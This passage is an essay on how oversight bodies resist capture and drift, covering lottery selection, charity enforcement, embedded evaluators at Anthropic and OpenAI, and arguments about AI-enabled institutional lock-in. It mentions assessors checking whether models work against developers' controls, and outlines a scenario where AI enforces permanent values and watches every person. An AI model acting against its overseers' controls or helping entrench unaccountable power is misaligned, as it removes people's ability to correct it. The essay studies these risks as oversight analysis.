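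Self-selection hadn't given the foundation much independence anyway, because governments that couldn't choose or remove its trustees could still stop using its standards. In October 2008, as banks' losses grew, the European Union threatened to override a rule on valuing financial assets. The trustees let the standard-setters change the rule within days, without their usual public consultation.

A power to approve new members lets outsiders block a crony but not install one of their own. It therefore works against insularity and self-dealing, with less risk of outside takeover than a power to appoint members. There is little public evidence that the Monitoring Board has improved the choice of trustees, since it would normally settle objections in private.

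Approvers also have their own aims. In 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, urged the foundation to put financial accounting ahead of its newer work on sustainability. He warned that the SEC might otherwise reconsider how freely foreign companies could use the foundation's standards in America. People will see this as a defence against drift or as political pressure, depending on whether they want the foundation to stick to accounting or value the newer work.

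### Choosing the selectors by lottery

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership and so no obvious electorate. Each year a nominating committee fills about half the seats on the IETF's leadership bodies. A lottery picks the committee's ten voting members from volunteers, who mostly qualify by attending three of the last five meetings. Sitting leaders can't volunteer, and no more than two of the ten can have the same employer. Another body must confirm the committee's choices.

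Anyone can check the draw. The committee's chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers and announces which future public numbers, such as the winning numbers in certain national lotteries, will decide the result. When those numbers come out, the chair puts them into a published formula that picks the ten names, and anyone else who does the same gets the same names. The list has to be final before the numbers are known, because otherwise the chair could rearrange it to favour friends. In 2006 the list came out too late and the chair ordered a second draw, which was also awkward because anyone who can order a redraw can throw out a result they dislike.

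The lottery works against capture because nobody knows in advance whom to lobby. If a company's allies make up a fifth of a large pool, they have only about a 0.6% chance of winning at least six of the ten places, even without the limit on employers. If they make up two-fifths, the chance is 17%, so the lottery depends on a pool that is hard to pack.

No faction has taken over the IETF in about three decades of choosing its selectors by lottery, but there is no similar organisation without a lottery to compare it with. The selectors may know little about the candidates, and they can't be more varied than the meeting attendees they are drawn from.

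### Someone who can sue

State attorneys general enforce the rules for most American charities, and they have very few staff to do it. Cindy Lott, Elizabeth Boris and colleagues counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff overseeing charities nationwide in 2016. Nearly a third of the states and territories they covered had less than one. These offices can act decisively when a case becomes a scandal, as the Hershey settlements showed, but they won't notice a slow change in a foundation's grants.

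Enforcement still seems to help. Mihir Desai and Robert Yetman compared US states and found that charities spent more on their charitable work in states whose laws made mismanagement easier to detect. States differ in many other ways, so this is only moderate evidence. Lawsuits work best against self-dealing, because it leaves a record of contracts and payments, and worst against drift from a vague purpose.

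One remedy is to let more people sue but make them get permission first. In England, anyone with an interest in a charity, or any two residents of the area a local charity serves, can go to court if the Charity Commission or a judge agrees. A rule like this would have given the people of Chattanooga a way to challenge Benwood's trustees. However, trustees who fear lawsuits may avoid decisions that are unusual but right.

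### Staff, money and information

Independent overseers who know too little can do harm. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied American companies that had to add outside directors after rule changes in the early 2000s. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where they couldn't. Duchin and his colleagues judged how easily outsiders could learn partly by how many stock analysts followed each company and how closely the analysts' forecasts agreed.

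An oversight body therefore needs people who can understand the company's records and a right to see those records without managers' permission. It also needs money that the company can't cut off. Meta's Oversight Board has had this through its trust, but OpenAI's directors lacked it in 2023. These measures protect against capture but carry some risk of drift, because full-time staff can end up running a part-time board. Henry Ford II made roughly this complaint about the Ford Foundation.

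### Bans on later jobs

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to work for, so the hope of a job can sway their decisions even if nobody makes an offer.

Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite among SEC lawyers. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had, if anything, pursued their cases harder. A lawyer who wins tough cases shows a skill that those firms pay for. A trustee who delays the release of a profitable model is probably more like the patent examiner, since AI companies don't need to hire people for their skill at stopping releases.

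In 2002 the lead examiner of Riggs Bank in Washington took a job at the bank, and Congress later barred senior examiners, for one year, from joining a bank they had recently supervised. Such bans cost little to administer, but they shrink the pool of willing experts. A similar ban would have forced Anthropic to choose between having Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee and having him as an executive.

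### Published votes and reasons

Publishing its reasoning protects a body mainly against drift, because outsiders can compare that reasoning with the body's founding purpose. Publication can also make members more cautious. In 1993 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Most members had previously believed that no verbatim record survived. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement after the change.

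Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later analysed the language of the transcripts. Newer members came better prepared and cited more data, but read more from scripts and debated less. The researchers judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. For an AI oversight body, publishing votes and reasons after a delay probably makes sense, while recording every conversation might move the real discussion elsewhere.

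### Dated tests and renewal

A specific purpose makes drift visible, as it did when the San Francisco Foundation tried to spend Beryl Buck's money outside Marin County. A founder can also set tests with deadlines, or schedule a review at which the body must be renewed or closed. Texas has used such reviews for state agencies since 1977. Most agencies are reviewed about every 12 years and are abolished unless the legislature renews them. The state has abolished or merged around 90.

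Automatic closure is a good defence against drift but a poor one against capture, because opponents can close a body just by preventing a vote on its renewal. The US Export-Import Bank, which finances exports, had to stop making new loans for five months in 2015 because its critics in Congress held up its renewal. An AI company could do the same to overseers it found inconvenient if they needed its consent to continue.

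### Inspectors inside AI companies

Overseers who meet a few times a year need someone to inspect the company for them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. These evaluators resemble the visitors who inspect monasteries for their orders, though some are meant to stay at the companies they evaluate.

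In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started work. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and can use its internal tools much as its own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them.

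This last power matters a great deal. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and describe what was missing.

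*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check but said the details could help other labs go faster. He may well be right, but readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing, and the company itself decides what to redact.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes what each of the four assessors will do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give some of the terms.

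| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |
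| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the public can't test those models. But the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

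Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

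The inspectors also depend on the companies for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is unusually frank about the effects. METR let any company drop out without public disclosure, seldom fought over redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stood by its conclusions but wrote that the need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced these choices.

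Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules that apply to accountants.

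The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard for independent evaluations that Transluce plans to use in its report. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers. He adds that the standard can't address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. A longer questionnaire would easily fix the first problem, but the second will remain as long as companies choose their own evaluators.

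These critics show that the inspectors have reasons to go easy on the companies, but METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, so any capture of METR is incomplete. METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

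### Do bank examiners become captured?

Anthropic compares the METR team to resident bank examiners, who work for years inside the banks they supervise. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. One interviewee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were slow to challenge them.

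Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that when a US regulator closed local offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and risk. This suggests that what examiners learn from being close to banks outweighs the independence they lose. But the study compared nearby offices with distant ones. It didn't compare short and long stays inside a bank, so we can't use it to tell when an examiner has stayed too long.

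The agency that examiners work for may matter more than where they are based. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied American banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

The most convincing evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half of them, paid these auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Unlike banks, which can't dismiss their government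 examiners, AI companies still choose their own inspectors.

Rotating inspectors is the usual way to keep them from growing too close to the people they oversee. America's nuclear regulator normally moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. In OpenAI's pilots, six weeks is probably too short for Transluce's team to become captured, but it may also be too short for the team to learn how the company works.

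### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to rely on auditors at all. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence. This would also limit the harm from a captured inspector, since other experts could dispute the inspector's conclusions. But publication conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, and some evidence would help competitors or criminals.

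Other proposals change who appoints or pays the overseers. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. Licences would have lasted three years, and the attorney general could have revoked the licence of an organisation that lost its independence from the industry. The bill didn't pass that year.

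In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The Assembly appoints members for three years on the secretary-general's recommendation, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. That limit should keep the panel varied, but governments that dislike the panel's findings can influence who joins next.

These proposals focus on inspectors' initial access and independence, and less on who will run the inspecting organisations in 20 years. METR and Transluce are nonprofits whose boards probably choose their own successors too, so an oversight body that relies on them is also trusting those boards not to drift.

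### A nine-seat body: an illustration

The following illustrative design is untested. It is for a hypothetical body that oversees one AI developer and can halt the release or internal use of a model. The design treats capture as a more urgent danger than drift, because the developer will have far more money than its overseers and a strong reason to influence them.

Six of the nine members are co-opted. A panel of ten chooses the other three, and a public lottery draws that panel each year from qualified volunteers. Everyone serves a single nine-year term, with one seat falling vacant each year, so no member needs colleagues' votes to stay. A co-opted candidate needs six votes from the eight remaining members. Only five of those eight are co-opted, so they can't fill the seat without the vote of at least one member chosen by the panel. If nobody gets six votes within 90 days, the panel picks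 from the candidates who got at least four.

The number of panel seats determines how fast drift happens. Suppose that each co-opted newcomer shares the views of a random colleague, as in the earlier example, and that the panel's choices hold typical outside views. When a co-opted member leaves, five of the eight who remain are co-opted, so the newcomer has on average five-eighths of the co-opted members' remaining difference from outside views. Each replacement therefore leaves 93.75% of the founders' distinctive outlook across the six co-opted seats. With three panel seats, that outlook halves after about 11 replacements, or 16 years. With two it would take about 25 years, and with four about 12. The real pace should be slower if the panel looks for commitment to the purpose as well as fresh views.

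The body also needs money. Thirty staff at $400,000 each cost $12 million a year, which a $300 million endowment could cover by spending 4% annually. The developer would provide the endowment in cash at the start, since shares would give the overseers a stake in the developer's profits.

| Choice | Failure it accepts |
|---|---|
| One nine-year term | A weak member stays for years, and good ones leave when they know the most |
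| Three seats filled by a lottery-drawn panel | The founders' outlook fades faster, and the volunteers may all come from one small field |
| Six votes out of eight for co-opted members | A minority can block good candidates and gamble on the panel |
| At least three members with technical experience in AI safety | Many of them will have friends at the developer |
| An endowment and thirty staff | The staff may come to run the body |
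| Inspectors whom the body picks and pays, replaced every three years | They leave soon after they have learned the company's systems |
| An outside arbiter for disputed redactions | Some trade secrets will get out |
| No job with any AI developer for three years after leaving | Some of the best candidates will refuse to serve |
| Votes and reasons published after six months | Members may write for the public instead of arguing with one another |
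| Lawsuits by the attorney general, or by two former members with a court's permission | Former members can use the courts to continue old quarrels |
| A public review every five years, after which the body continues unless a court closes it | A useless body may survive |

The review needs tests that the body could fail. For example, the body might have to report publicly by 31 March each year whether its staff examined every model the developer used internally in the previous year, and whether they did so before or after that use began. Outsiders would easily notice a missed deadline, but they would find it harder to judge whether the body had "benefited humanity".

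The ban on later jobs may be the hardest part to enforce. California, where several leading developers are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job, so the ban might need to be set by law, as it is for bank examiners. The body should also keep a current list of people willing to run the company for a few months, so that it doesn't lack a replacement as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

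## Would a body that never changed be safer?

A body that never changed would probably not be safer, because it would keep its founders' mistakes along with their good ideas. It still makes sense to prevent members from changing some rules, mainly those that they or the company will one day want to break. For AI safety bodies, permanence may matter less than it seems, since the danger they guard against could arrive long before they have time to drift.

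### The dead hand

In *Fondation*, a 1757 article for the French *Encyclopédie*, Turgot argued that permanent endowments can fail even if they don't drift, though he thought nearly all of them did. Enthusiasm fades with habit, so hospital staff stop noticing the groans that horrify a first-time visitor. Inspectors grow lazy too, so they need inspecting themselves. When inflation reduced its income, a hospital would close beds but keep paying its chaplains.

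Even if a founder prevents all this, the foundation may go on serving a need that has disappeared. Europe was still full of leper hospitals in Turgot's day, although leprosy had almost vanished, because some people lived off them and closing them was a lot of trouble. Turgot wanted governments to redirect or abolish old foundations, and citizens to pay for new projects by voluntary subscription, which would stop when the need did. Subscriptions may suit a town that wants to help its poor, but they would be a bad way to fund an oversight body if the most likely subscribers were the people it oversees.

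English judges were still defending founders' wishes a century later. In 1859 Sir John Romilly, one of the most senior, said his court would not modernise even a charitable trust of the "most useless description", according to History Today's *Good for Nothing*. Arthur Hobhouse, a lawyer who became a charity commissioner, found that most people wouldn't even discuss reform because it seemed disrespectful to founders. He therefore set out to attack that respect, as he explained in a letter printed in the *Memoir of Lord Hobhouse*.

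*The dead hand* (1880), a collection of Hobhouse's addresses, argued, in The Spectator's summary, that the will of the dead should not interfere with the advantages of the living. The usual objection was that people would stop giving. The reply was that the Reformation began with an attack on endowments and ended with many new ones. Giving might have been higher still without the attack, but donors evidently didn't insist on permanence.

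In an 1869 essay reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*, Mill took a middle position. He would protect a founder's purpose for as long as anyone could reasonably foresee its effects, perhaps fifty or a hundred years. After that the state could change it, but only to another lasting purpose, so that a government short of money couldn't just spend the fund. Mill wanted this protection because he thought majorities were bad judges of unusual ideas. His example was a man whom the newspapers mocked after he left money for an animal hospital. Mill thought the hospital would be useful and that such a donor appeared less than once in several centuries.

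Revision by outsiders was just as contentious. The Lord Mayor and Aldermen of London ran Emanuel Hospital, a nearly 300-year-old charity in Westminster, as an almshouse for about twenty people and a school for about sixty children, whom they and their colleagues nominated. In 1871 Hobhouse and two fellow commissioners proposed merging it with three other charities to create three schools of 300 pupils each. The aldermen would have kept three of the twenty seats on the governing body. They called the plan robbery, and the House of Lords rejected it by eight votes, though an amended version passed the Commons two years later.

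The aldermen were defending their patronage, and they argued that the country would still need "hewers of wood and drawers of water". But outsiders who update an old purpose have their own preferences, and the aldermen's supporters had a fair point that the new schools would charge fees although the founder had meant the money for the poor.

### What is worth fixing?

Critics of the dead hand were mostly discussing gifts of money, but an oversight body's purpose is often closer to a promise to resist temptation. Such a promise does little good if the people who made it can withdraw it when the temptation arrives. The Reuters guardians, for example, waived their rule against a single controlling owner when a prospective one made an offer. Other people also act on these promises. A company that offers to delay a dangerous model if its rivals do the same needs those rivals to believe the offer.

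This is a good argument for restricting the people who would profit from a change, but it doesn't require restricting everyone. The US Constitution lets Congress change its members' pay, but the change takes effect only after the next House election. A delay like this removes much of the temptation to change a rule for personal gain, and still allows the rule to be corrected.

A rule is a good candidate for permanence if the people who can change it will be most tempted to do so when it matters most, and if the reasons for it are unlikely to go out of date. A rule based on a forecast is a poor candidate. Mill's test is similar, since it ties protection to how far ahead a founder could see. In AI, a founder writing a detailed technical rule might see two or three years ahead.

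| Possible rule for an AI safety body | Fix or revise? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Members own no stake in the developer | Fix | The temptation never goes away |
| The developer can't dismiss members or cut their funding | Fix against the developer, but let a court intervene | A bad body still needs a remedy |
| Independent people test each model before the developer uses it | Fix the duty and revise the tests | Tests go out of date quickly |
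| A set level of capability triggers a pause | Revise often | The level rests on a forecast |
| What counts as benefiting humanity | Revise slowly, with outsiders' consent | The founders may be wrong, and so may their successors |

The last row is the hardest to decide. Leaving the body's purpose open makes drift more likely, but fixing it assumes that the founders had nothing left to learn about right and wrong.

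### Could AI make a body permanent?

No rule has ever made a body permanent, because others eventually replace the people who apply it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that AGI, defined as AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove this limit. It argues that an institution could then pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but says little about how likely this is.

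They argue that a stored mind, unlike a written charter, could answer questions the founders never considered. Francis of Assisi's friars fought for generations over whether they could use goods that the pope owned on their behalf. They could have asked a faithful copy of Francis. But nobody can copy a human mind yet, and an AI trained on his few writings would have had to guess at most answers. An AI could model living founders better, because it could question them about hard cases.

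The best-supported part of the argument is that a stored mind can be kept intact. Suppose each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of an error at a particular point. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%. Storing copies on several continents protects against fires and earthquakes that would damage every copy in one place. Human boards have no comparable safeguard and can lose their range of views by chance alone. But error correction preserves whatever was in the original, including the founders' mistakes.

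A perfectly stored mind would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning could change its values. The proposed defence is to wake untouched copies of the original for each hard question, brief them in different ways and compare their answers. This would partly solve Turgot's problem of who inspects the inspectors, because the last inspector would be a copy that had no time to become corrupt.

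The drawback is that the original AI makes the final decision while knowing the least. If experience had taught the working AI something important, the original might mistake it for drift. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a very cautious institution might have to keep its AIs away from certain arguments, or even halt progress in philosophy. They are less sure of this part than of the storage, and say they can't rule out every source of drift. The plan also assumes that developers can give an AI the values they intend, which they can't yet do reliably.

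Enforcement is the part least relevant to a company's trust or foundation, because it requires an institution with uncontested military and economic power, in which AI does every essential job. No soldier or clerk could bring such an institution down by refusing to work, and it could assign an AI to watch each person. OpenAI's staff undid their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. A body that relied on AI for everything wouldn't face that threat, which would be welcome if the body was right but very dangerous if it was wrong. A trust such as Anthropic's doesn't have uncontested military and economic power, but a government or an alliance of governments might acquire it.

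### Would anything really last that long?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues against the view that, apart from preventing extinction, nothing people do now will predictably affect the distant future. He thinks that values have changed so much in the past partly because people die and can't control what the next generation believes, and that AI could end both limits. Self-perpetuating boards have always had to choose from the candidates available, but members who could design their successors would no longer have that restriction.

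MacAskill also argues that a government doesn't need a perfect method of keeping power at the start. If it can secure its power for ten years, it may use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He isn't confident that any of these events will happen, but he expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be.

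One objection is that almost nothing in history has lasted without changing. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but the ball settles because of friction, and people disagree about whether anything similar acts on society.

His better evidence is that specific causes of change, such as death, might disappear. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Coups, revolutions and foreign armies evidently remove most dictators before ageing does, so permanence would depend on preventing those too.

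Institutions that keep thinking about ethics might also end up agreeing, wherever they started. In that case, a founder's values would last only if the institution refused to think about them. Even if an effect lasts, people today may not be able to tell whether it will be good. This is probably the most serious difficulty for MacAskill's argument, which requires effects that are predictably good or bad as well as lasting.

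### Keeping a founding mistake

If a body could stop itself from drifting, it would pose the opposite danger, because it would also lose the usual way of correcting its founders. MacAskill compares reloading an original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped to write stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any amendment on that point until then. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The clause did great harm for twenty years, and it would have continued to do harm if it had had no end date and an incorruptible enforcer.

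A simple calculation shows how confident a founder would need to be to prefer permanence. Suppose a body's purpose is either right or wrong. Each year, a right purpose has a chance d of becoming wrong, and a wrong purpose has a chance c of being corrected. In the long run, a body that can change has the right purpose a fraction c/(c + d) of the time. A fixed body does better only if the founder's chance of being right at the start is higher than that.

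If d is 0.5%, Philip Trammell's rough figure for long-lived institutions, and c is 1%, a fixed purpose is safer only if the founder is more than two-thirds likely to be right. If the founder is 90% likely to be right, a fixed body keeps that 90% chance, while a changeable body's chance of being right falls to 72% after a century. After five years it is still 88%, so permanence gains very little over a short period.

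Nobody has measured c, and the model treats all mistakes as equally bad. Still, it gives a reason to look for rules that make correction easier without making drift easier. Finnveden and colleagues propose an institution that resists every kind of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is much better than fixing the values themselves, but someone still has to decide who votes and what counts as reflection, and those decisions could also be mistaken.

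### Decades of drift or failure within a few years?

Most of the evidence on self-perpetuating bodies covers decades or centuries, while AI changes within months. METR found in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold during an Anthropic trustee's one-year term and about 100,000-fold between reviews held every five years. The trend may well not last that long, but a body's rules have to work if it does.

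Drift is usually slow, so there is a case for worrying about failures that could come earlier. A body with a 1% chance each year of losing its purpose has only about a 5% chance of doing so within five years. Even if its members stayed completely loyal to that purpose, the body could fail much sooner because it didn't know what the company had built, had nobody who understood it, or lost a confrontation, as OpenAI's board did in five days.

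Drift could be a serious problem because these bodies may not behave like old foundations. At a rate of 10% a year, the most pessimistic guess for charities, a body would have a 41% chance of losing its purpose within five years. Anthropic's trust has already lost most of its original members, so these bodies may go through decades' worth of ordinary turnover in much less time. AGI may also take longer than expected. In the forecasts MacAskill cited in 2025, it had a 77% chance of arriving by 2045, which left a 23% chance that a safety body would need to keep its purpose for at least twenty years before AGI. If AI makes lock-in possible, even a small drift just before then could have permanent effects.

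For now, early failure looks like a larger risk than drift. Its causes are already visible, since the bodies lack expertise and staff and have limited information. The case for rapid drift rests mostly on turnover, which doesn't prove that a body's purpose has changed. Drift would matter more if AI progress slowed, or if a body got through the next few years with its powers intact. Its members would then control something far more valuable, and more people would want to influence who succeeded them.
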